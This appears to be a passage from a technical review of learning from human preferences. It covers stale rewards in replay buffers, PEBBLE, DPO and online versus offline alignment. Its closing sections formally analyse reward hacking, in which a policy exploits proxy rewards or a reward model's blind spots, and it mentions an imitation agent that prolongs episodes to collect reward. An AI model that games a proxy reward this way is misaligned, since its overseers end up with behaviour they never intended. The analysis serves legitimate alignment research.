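The potential $\Phi$ is a weighted sum of five features of the state, such as how close the agents are to the landmarks. As long as the weights stay fixed, the reward derived from $\Phi$ cannot change which policy is best, because the terms from successive steps cancel. A language model set the weights from written instructions, and in one version of the experiment it chose new weights for every episode. The buffer held 5,000 episodes, each with rewards computed from the weights in use when it was collected.

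Teams succeeded in 74.4% of episodes without shaping, but in only 15.2% when the shaping weights changed constantly, and all five of those runs collapsed. When the weights moved only a fifth of the way towards each new setting, success rose to 86.7%, so the shaping itself was useful. The shaping reward was also only about 5% as large as the task reward, too small to have outweighed it.

Stale scores are one of four mechanisms that Keddouri and colleagues propose to explain the collapse, and their experiment does not separate them. They did not try relabelling, although they could have recomputed the shaping reward from stored states and the new weights. When they added the agents' estimates together instead of combining them with QMIX's network, changing weights lowered success only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the variation between runs. The buffer worked the same way in both cases,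 so stale scores alone cannot explain the collapse.

The critic may explain the result of another of their tests. They switched a trained team to new weights once and kept them fixed for 5,000 episodes. Success fell from 80% to 0.5% or less under each of three instructions. The new weights did not change the best policy, but the critic's estimates were out of date, and old scores in the buffer may have added to the problem.

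Changing the shaping weights every episode did no such damage on a foraging task, where shaping raised teams' success rate from 0.1% to 95.0%. A helpful reward that keeps changing can therefore be far better than a stable one that gives the agent nothing to learn from.

### A replay buffer that stores no rewards

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested a value-based agent, which the 2017 experiments on human comparisons had not done. They used the same kind of comparisons and much the same reward model, but trained the agent with an extended form of DQN. Each entry in its replay buffer records what the agent saw, did and saw next, but no reward. The current reward model scores the entries each time the algorithm draws a batch, so no stored rewards can go out of date.

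Scoring the entries used in each update took about as much compute as relabelling the buffer would have. The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 agent steps at a time. In each such period, the agent made 25,000 updates with 32 entries each, which required 800,000 scores. Relabelling a full buffer would have required a million.

The critic had little time to adjust to each new version of the reward model. Its targets came from a copy of the network that the algorithm refreshed every 8,000 steps, which allows about twelve rounds of training per version. With a discount factor of 0.99, twelve rounds are guaranteed in the idealised case to remove at least 11% of an error, or about 30% if every target uses three steps of rewards, as some did. The errors that shrink most slowly are those that are the same for every state and action, and these don't affect the agent's choices, which may be why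 the agent learned well anyway.

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games. In their full method, the agent first imitated demonstrations by an expert game tester and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, which in most experiments came from a program that knew the game's score. It beat pure imitation in seven games and played better than humans in Pong and Enduro. An appendix compares the scores of the agent without demonstrations with those of the 2017 policy-gradient agent:

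| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | Policy gradient, 5,500 | DQN, 3,400 comparisons | Policy gradient, 3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |

With the smaller budgets, DQN led in three games, trailed in two and tied in one. With the larger budgets, the policy gradient led in four of the six, though by only one point in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that reward learning works with both algorithms "with comparable success", and these scores support that conclusion.

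The table is weaker evidence about which algorithm handles a changing reward better, because the two algorithms would also score differently on a fixed reward. In Enduro, where random exploration rarely earns reward, a policy gradient can fail even if the reward never changes. The zero scores evidently come from agents trained on comparisons made by a program, since the 2017 agent trained on human feedback played the game well.

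A comparison with the same algorithm trained on the game's own score is more useful. With demonstrations, the agent trained on the learned reward beat that benchmark in Pong and Private Eye but scored lower in the other seven games. It did worst in Seaquest, scoring 500 points against 12,400, because it never learned to bring its submarine to the surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because they had hidden the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, which it could outweigh by staying down and shooting for longer. Preference comparisons also don't show how much more one event is worth than another. Agents trained on a finished, frozen reward model did no better than those trained while it was changing, which also suggests that changes in the reward model were not the main obstacle.

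### How PEBBLE works

Lee and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots. Their algorithm, PEBBLE, goes through these steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without a teacher. Its reward is $\log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$, where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those it has already visited, so it earns more for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. A teacher compares pairs of clips. By default, the algorithm selects pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is close to 50%, since the answers to these are the hardest to predict.
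3. Three reward models train on all the comparisons so far.
4. The new reward models relabel the entire replay buffer.
5. SAC, the soft actor-critic algorithm, trains the agent on the buffer while it collects new experience, until the next session with the teacher.

The rewards from the exploration phase measure novelty and have nothing to do with the task, but once the reward model has relabelled this experience, the critic can learn the task from it. An off-policy algorithm can therefore use both the policy and the experience that exploration produced, while an on-policy algorithm can keep the policy but has to discard the experience.

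The reward also changed far fewer times than the 500 in the Atari experiments, although the changes came closer together. A budget of 1,400 comparisons lasted ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart, on the Walker and on Cheetah, another simulated runner, and twenty sessions on the four-legged Quadruped. The reward stayed fixed after the last session, so the critic could adjust to it during the rest of training.

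Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call the computation needed to relabel the whole buffer the main limitation of this approach. In PEBBLE's experiments, relabelling needed little computation. The buffer held roughly 200,000 entries by the tenth session, while SAC would process about 20 million between two sessions if it made one update per step with PEBBLE's batch size of 1,024. The limitation is more serious when the reward model is a large network that processes images or text.

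In the main experiments, the teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks, averaged over ten runs. It also matched SAC in six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, though with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. The researchers then acted as the teachers and got a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for their backflip, but such demonstrations have no score, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

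To find out what relabelling contributed, Lee and colleagues trained the Quadruped with 1,400 comparisons and added the parts of the algorithm one at a time. Relabelling improved SAC's performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further. This is more direct evidence that stale scores harm an off-policy learner than the QMIX collapse is, because only the relabelling changed. However, it comes from a single task.

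### Data efficiency or tolerance

PEBBLE also outperformed Preference PPO, a version of the 2017 method that Lee and colleagues rebuilt with PPO. On the locomotion tasks, Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 comparisons, whereas PEBBLE needed 1,400 to match SAC trained on the true reward. If on-policy learning were much better at tolerating a changing reward, switching from the true reward to a learned one should have hurt PPO less than SAC.

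Besides using different learning algorithms, the two methods chose their comparisons differently, and only PEBBLE had an exploration phase. *B-Pref* removed those other differences and tuned each algorithm's settings separately for every task. PEBBLE still did better on most of the four tasks, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Three of the benchmark's four authors had also developed PEBBLE, so a replication by another group would be useful.

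SAC's efficient use of data could account for most of this lead. It affects the reward model as well as the policy, because the teacher compares whatever behaviour the agent can produce at the time. In *B-Pref*, a budget of 2,000 comparisons on the Walker lasted ten sessions, which ended after about 200,000 steps for PEBBLE and 320,000 for the PPO version. If PPO's policy is still clumsy by then, the teacher never sees skilled behaviour. The reward model then becomes outdated as the policy improves, and further training does not correct it. This would explain why Preference PPO stayed below PPO even after much longer training.

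One could measure tolerance separately by calculating how much of its true-reward performance each algorithm keeps when trained on a learned reward. *B-Pref* divides each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, but its definition does not specify whether that second agent uses SAC or PPO when the PPO version is scored. A cleaner experiment would record the sequence of reward models from one run and train both algorithms on it, giving each as much experience as it needs. Neither paper did this. Their results support the claim that SAC with relabelling tolerates a changing reward, but not that it does so better than PPO.

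### Teachers who make mistakes

PEBBLE's main results depend on a teacher who never errs. *B-Pref* varied this with six simulated teachers:

| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs most often on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when neither clip earns much reward |
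| Tying | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

For a clip of 50 steps, the short-sighted teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten.

Both PEBBLE and the PPO version did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers. On the Quadruped, the skipping and tying teachers produced better agents than the perfect one. Both methods often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. Softening the labels to allow for 10% random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, barely helped PEBBLE on the Walker.

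Relabelling does not protect against such errors, because it gives every entry the newest reward model's score whether or not that score is right. It can even increase the error. In the example of the robot that repeats one action, suppose the true reward is 0.5 and the scores from the four versions of the reward model are scattered randomly around it. The old scores average to the correct value, but relabelling replaces them all with 0.1. PEBBLE reduces this risk by using three reward models instead of one.

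In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) studied a harsher case by training PEBBLE on the answers of 100 simulated annotators, who differed in how random and short-sighted they were and gave up to 20% wrong answers. Inconsistent answers make the reward fluctuate between updates, and Xue and colleagues argue that policy training amplifies these fluctuations until the policy can collapse. Their method recomputes the reward every time it draws a batch, but it also stabilizes the reward model. The network first converts each state and action into a probability distribution over an internal code, and a strong penalty keeps that distribution close to a fixed one, which narrows the range of the rewards. The method restored much of PEBBLE's performance on locomotion and robot-arm tasks, which suggests that recomputing rewards is of limited use while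 the reward model is erratic.

However, some wrong scores do little harm. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, took 50,000 steps of random behaviour and labelled every one with the lowest possible reward. They trained the reward model on these labels before any human feedback and put the data into the agent's replay buffer. The labels are wrong wherever a random action happened to be useful, but random behaviour earns so little that the errors are small. They added this step to PEBBLE and three other SAC-based methods, and tested each on nine simulated robot tasks. Learning improved significantly in 23 of the 36 combinations and got significantly worse in none. The approach also worked with human teachers in a 16-person study.

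### Imitation from a replay buffer

Christiano and colleagues had pointed to adversarial imitation as a case where policy gradients worked despite a changing reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that an off-policy algorithm can work there too. It replaced TRPO with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method, and used the latest discriminator to compute rewards for each batch sampled from the buffer. On average, the agent needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment.

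That saving matters most for physical robots. The earlier method could take 25 million steps with TRPO, or about 10 million with PPO. A robot that acts 20 times a second would have to run continuously for two weeks to take 25 million steps, but only for a day and a half to take a tenth as many.

The replay buffer causes another problem in adversarial imitation. The discriminator should learn to tell the expert from the current policy, but the buffer contains behaviour from every policy so far. In principle, one can correct for this by weighting each entry according to how much more likely it is under the current policy than in the buffer. These weights are hard to estimate and can make the discriminator's updates very noisy, so Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the algorithm worked well without them. They did penalise the discriminator's gradients to keep it from overfitting.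 The reward in adversarial imitation changes continually, so their success leaves little reason to think that a changing reward requires on-policy training.

Kostrikov and colleagues also found a fault in the reward that is present whichever algorithm is used. The usual reward in adversarial imitation is never negative, so an agent can gain by making an episode last longer. Suppose the expert walks from a start to a midpoint and then to the goal, while the agent returns from the midpoint to the start once before going on to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives the agent 0.69 for each step to the midpoint, 0 for the step back and 1.10 for the step to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's direct route only 1.78. The researchers corrected this by also learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode.

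In tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls, the same fault helps the agent, because it can learn to stay upright from any positive reward. Good performance on these tasks therefore does not prove that the discriminator learned anything useful.

### Learning offline from wrong rewards

Offline reinforcement learning goes further than a replay buffer, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and never acts during training. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline learning can produce good policies from completely wrong rewards. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1, in tasks such as Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy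 that had collected the data, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true reward. This happened with five algorithms and on dozens of datasets.

Li and colleagues explain this by two conditions. The algorithms are pessimistic, which means that they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data don't show. The agent therefore behaves as though it were solving

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded data},$$

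where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the return it assigns to policy $\pi$. The data must also be favourable, in the sense that policies which stay within them do well on the true task. If both conditions hold, the wrong reward can only choose among good policies.

In a small grid world that illustrates the mechanism, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop early when the agent touches lava but continue when it reaches the key, where it can stay indefinitely. The algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that occurs $n$ times in the data, so the penalty is five times as large for an action seen four times as for one seen a hundred times. It also starts from the lowest possible value for anything beyond the recordings. A path into lava gets a low value because the data end there. The agent goes to the key under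 all three wrong rewards, while an agent that only copies the data fails.

This protection does not extend to PEBBLE or the DQN agent, which explore while they learn. An exploring agent can leave familiar behaviour and find situations that the reward model scores too highly. Li and colleagues contrast offline learning with online learning, where the reward must rank policies correctly far beyond the recorded data. More varied data also weaken the protection because they allow more policies, including bad ones that a wrong reward might favour.

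The result also makes learned rewards harder to evaluate. An agent trained offline on a reward model may succeed because the recordings are good, even if the reward model is poor. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control. They also warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

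## The case for training without a separate reward model

Relabelling and fresh experience both limit the harm a changing reward does to the policy. A third approach drops the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so no stored score can go out of date and no critic has to learn from a changing reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO.

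### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, written here with its normalising factor:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, so the formula is hard to use for finding the policy. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

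$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers have the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. If $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the cross-entropy loss for the comparison becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

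This is the loss that normally trains a reward model, with $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r$ the implicit reward. Comparisons don't determine the reward's offset, but the offset doesn't affect the optimal policy.

Training on this loss is ordinary supervised learning from stored answers. Each step moves the parameters in the direction

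$$\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit reward, so pairs the policy already ranks correctly have little effect. When the researchers left this factor out, the language model could degenerate.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a person prefers A to B. The reference policy has the same probabilities, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 10, the update adds $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ to A's logit, the raw score used to compute its probability, and subtracts 0.5 from B's. The new probabilities are about 60%, 22% and 18%.

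A is now 2.7 times as likely as B, but their implicit rewards differ by only 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5% preference for A. To match a 73% preference, the model would have to make A about 22,000 times as likely as B. A small $\beta$ therefore lets a few comparisons change the policy drastically. The update also changed the probability of C, although nobody had judged C.

In the original experiments, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising posts and answering single questions.

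### Regret in place of reward

DPO treats a complete answer as one action, but people who judge a robot compare clips of many steps. A clip's regret is how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. In the grid-world driving task, regret explained people's choices better than summed reward did.

To calculate it, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the expected return after taking action $a$ there and acting optimally from then on. The optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. A clip's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, and the regret model of preferences is

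$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to return. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

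Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) that the two models have the same mathematical form. In both, a network assigns a number to each step, and the sums of these numbers predict people's choices. So if people choose by regret, a network trained as a reward model ends up approximating the optimal advantage.

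Using the optimal advantage as a reward is mostly harmless. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so the highest possible return is 0, and the agent gets it by always taking the action with the highest immediate reward. The best policy is the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. This may explain why the usual method works so well even though summed reward describes people's choices poorly. It also suggests that the reinforcement learning stage is unnecessary, since the agent could pick the action with the highest predicted advantage.

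A fitted network, however, has errors and an arbitrary offset, which can determine whether the agent ever finishes, as in the maze. With reinforcement learning, the agent learns to continue forever if some loop earns a positive total, and to finish if every loop's total is negative. Knox and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with using the network directly, by picking the action with the highest output, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the better method in 73 of them. The offset does not affect direct use, because adding a constant to every action's output leaves their order unchanged. A program that followed the regret model generated all the preference comparisons, so these runs do not test whether people follow that model.

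### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, combined the regret model with the idea behind DPO. They assumed that the agent's objective includes a bonus of strength $\alpha$ for varied actions, as in soft actor-critic. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

so the policy's own log-probabilities can replace the advantages in the regret model. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) raises the total log-probability of the actions in the preferred clip relative to those in the other.

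Suppose a policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in another clip 0.2 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the products of the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.02, so the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is $0.20/0.22 \approx 91\%$. The network cannot shift all its outputs by a constant, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. DPO is the special case in which each clip is one step long and both start from the same state.

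Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks with a simulated robot arm. For each task they recorded 2,500 episodes from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labeled pairs of 64-step clips by comparing their regret. They compared CPL mainly with a method that fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. CPL did better on five of the six tasks when each clip appeared in only one comparison. When the policies worked from images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks with the same number of comparisons. CPL also trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters. The labels matched CPL's assumption exactly, but human choices may not.

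CPL had mixed results with human comparisons. It scored 109 against the rival's 89 on one dataset for the one-legged Hopper, but only 48 against 72 on one Walker dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker comparisons did not follow regret, because they came from one person who used preset rules. With only 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset, the researchers also trained a separate network to predict people's choices and used it to label many more pairs. CPL therefore depended on a second learned model, although it needed no reward for each step.

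### Errors without a reward model

A policy fitted directly to comparisons still has an implicit reward, which can be wrong. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human ones. With all three methods, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy, much as it does with a separate reward model. When the constraint keeping the policy close to the reference was loose, the largest models were best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, was least affected.

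The researchers illustrate one cause with three answers, A, B and C. One comparison favours A over B, another favours B over A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1% each and C 99.8%. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods did shift substantial probability to behaviour outside the data.

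A separate reward model can also be wrong about C. But reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to the answers the policy gives, so a large shift towards C would incur a large penalty. DPO computes its loss only on answers in the dataset and never samples from the policy, so there is no sign during training that the policy now mostly answers C.

In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe methods like DPO as efficient and stable but unable to adapt to the model's changing behaviour. The data these methods train on have the same weakness as a stale reward model, because they cover the behaviour of an earlier policy.

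### Why fresh answers help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured the difference between offline and online training by using the same IPO loss for both. The offline version trained on a fixed set of compared answers. The online version sampled new pairs from the current policy, and a preference model chose the better answer in each pair. That preference model had learned from the same fixed comparisons, so the online version had no additional information about preferences. An 11-billion-parameter model, rather than human judges, labeled the original data and evaluated the results.

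On all four datasets, the online version achieved a higher best result and generally gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The preference model ranked answers more accurately than the offline policy's implicit reward did, which may partly explain the difference. As training continued, the preference model became less accurate on the policy's new answers, and the online policies eventually got worse as well.

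Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from an online run and used them as offline data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online result, as expected. Shuffling them removed most of the online advantage on three of the four datasets, although the policy saw the same answers and labels. Variety in the data therefore cannot explain the gap by itself. The policy benefited from comparisons of answers it was likely to give at that point in training. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers could be slightly out of date.

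### Online DPO against policy gradients

DPO's loss can also be applied to new comparisons collected during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with GRPO, a policy-gradient method, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A program checked the mathematics answers. A fixed reward model scored the answers to general instructions, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. In the semi-online version of DPO, a copy of the policy that was up to ten updates old generated the answers.

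| Training method | Mathematics: correct answers on Math500 | Instructions: AlpacaEval win rate | Instructions: Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO each scored higher on one of the two instruction tests, which GPT-4o judged, and their difference in mathematics was within the margin of error. Moving from fixed to fresh answers made far more difference than the choice between DPO and a policy gradient. In mathematics, training still worked well with answers from a policy up to 100 updates old, but on general instructions that delay made training too unstable.

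In this experiment, online DPO avoids reinforcement learning but still depends on a separate reward model for general instructions. It uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all would change nothing. The same change would double the advantages in the experiment's version of GRPO, which does not correct for scale. Online DPO should therefore tolerate a reward model whose scale changes during training, but the experiment did not test this because it kept the reward model fixed.

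Ranking answers does not protect training from a reward model's mistaken preferences. The reward model used by Lanchantin and colleagues gave higher scores to long answers, and answers grew longer under online and semi-online training. They had to correct for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. They also found that DPO training often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting, so leaving out reinforcement learning did not guarantee stability.

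### Which answers to compare

Fresh comparisons can still be uninformative. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good answer, which has a reward of 1, and two bad ones, which have a reward of 0. An existing algorithm, VPO, explores answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a benchmark, which here is mostly the good answer. It therefore favours the two bad answers, which nobody has yet compared with the good one. But VPO draws both sides of each comparison from its current policy, so it mostly compares the bad answers with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the good one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, there is at least a 16% chance that VPO stays far from the best policy for about 11,000 rounds.

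Comparing new answers with those of the reference policy can fail too. If the reference policy usually gives a terrible answer, the new answer wins almost every time, so the comparisons provide little information about which good answer is best. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that the average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers and no prompts. Their method fits an explicit reward as well as a policy, but online DPO also requires choosing which answers to compare.

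### What the policy has to learn

Even ideal new comparisons do not always make up for the missing reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which approach gives the better policy if comparisons are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

| Which ideal function the networks can represent | Better approach |
|---|---|
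| Both the true reward and the best policy | Equal |
| The true reward only | Reward model with reinforcement learning; online DPO cannot always close the gap |
| The best policy only | DPO |
| Neither, with equally limited networks | Equal, though online DPO can do better than both |

In the second case, reinforcement learning finds the best policy that the limited network can represent, whereas DPO finds the one that best predicts the comparisons, which may be worse. In the third case, a separate reward model loses information that DPO would have kept. Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model matched both predictions. The analysis assumes that online DPO's new comparisons reflect people's true preferences. If they come from a learned reward model, as in the Llama experiment on general instructions, online DPO is affected by that model's errors and can lose its advantage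 in the third case.

A policy also has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size. The reward model scores an answer once it is complete, but a language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time. Its probability for an early token must reflect everything that could follow. For an answer of two tokens, the value that the policy has to learn for the first token is

$$q^* = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

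where the average runs over the reference policy's choices of the second token. Suppose one continuation earns 1 and all others earn 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy picks the good continuation half the time, the first token's value is 0.93. If it does so 1% of the time, the value is 0.54. The reward is equally simple in both cases, but DPO has to learn a function that mixes it with the habits of the reference policy.

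Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more data. In a two-token task they construct, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 100 relevant features out of 10,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 11, ignoring constants. Achieving the faster rate requires a search over sets of features, which is impractical for large models. A practical estimator has a slower guaranteed rate, which is no better than DPO's at the amounts of data where the lower bound on DPO's error applies.

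The GPT-2 experiments are more direct evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of the quality or safety of answers, a separate reward model ranked answers better than DPO's implicit reward did, and its lead was larger with fewer comparisons. Google DeepMind also found in 2026 that its methods without a reward model were not competitive. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the 2023 results in DPO's favour came from a comparison with PPO on a weak reward model, a condition under which their theory predicts that DPO can win.

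## The case that reward error limits every algorithm

The fourth view is that the choice of algorithm matters little, because fresh experience, relabelling and direct training on comparisons change how a policy learns from human judgements without making the reward more accurate. A reward model is reliable only near the behaviour in its training data. Any algorithm that optimises for high scores moves the policy away from that behaviour and towards the reward model's mistakes, so the outcome depends on how far the policy moves, regardless of the algorithm.

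### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the proxy. The two rewards form a hackable pair if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

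Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because any gain in proxy reward is at least as large as the true reward for the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which earns twice the true reward.

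The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose the robot can also clean the attic half the time and do nothing otherwise, which earns 0.5 on average under both this proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so this proxy too ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If a policy can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the weights of the two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers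 the other. Such changes are possible even among policies that nearly maximise the proxy.

Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, such as the eight ways of choosing which rooms to clean. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this second theorem to require that the frequencies with which the policies visit states and take actions do not all lie on one line. But a neural network adjusts its probabilities continuously, so its possible policies don't form a finite list, and its learned reward is almost certainly hackable.

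That conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition counts every reversal, however small or unlikely to be found in training. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. Its proxies correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which for a car might be typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a policy whose true reward has peaked and begun to fall is not yet hacking the reward if it still earns more than the base policy.

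### How a small average error can ruin a policy

A reward model can fit its data almost perfectly and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose the reference policy gives ordinary answers with a true reward of 0, but once in 10,000 times it writes nonsense with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the nonsense a 10. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is about 0.001. With 1,000 comparisons of such answers, the raters have an 82% chance of never seeing the nonsense.

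In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$, the nonsense gets a weight of $0.0001 \times e^{10} \approx 2.2$ against 1 for everything else, so the optimal policy writes nonsense 69% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it does so only 1.5% of the time. The reward model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the stronger penalty reduces the harm it does.

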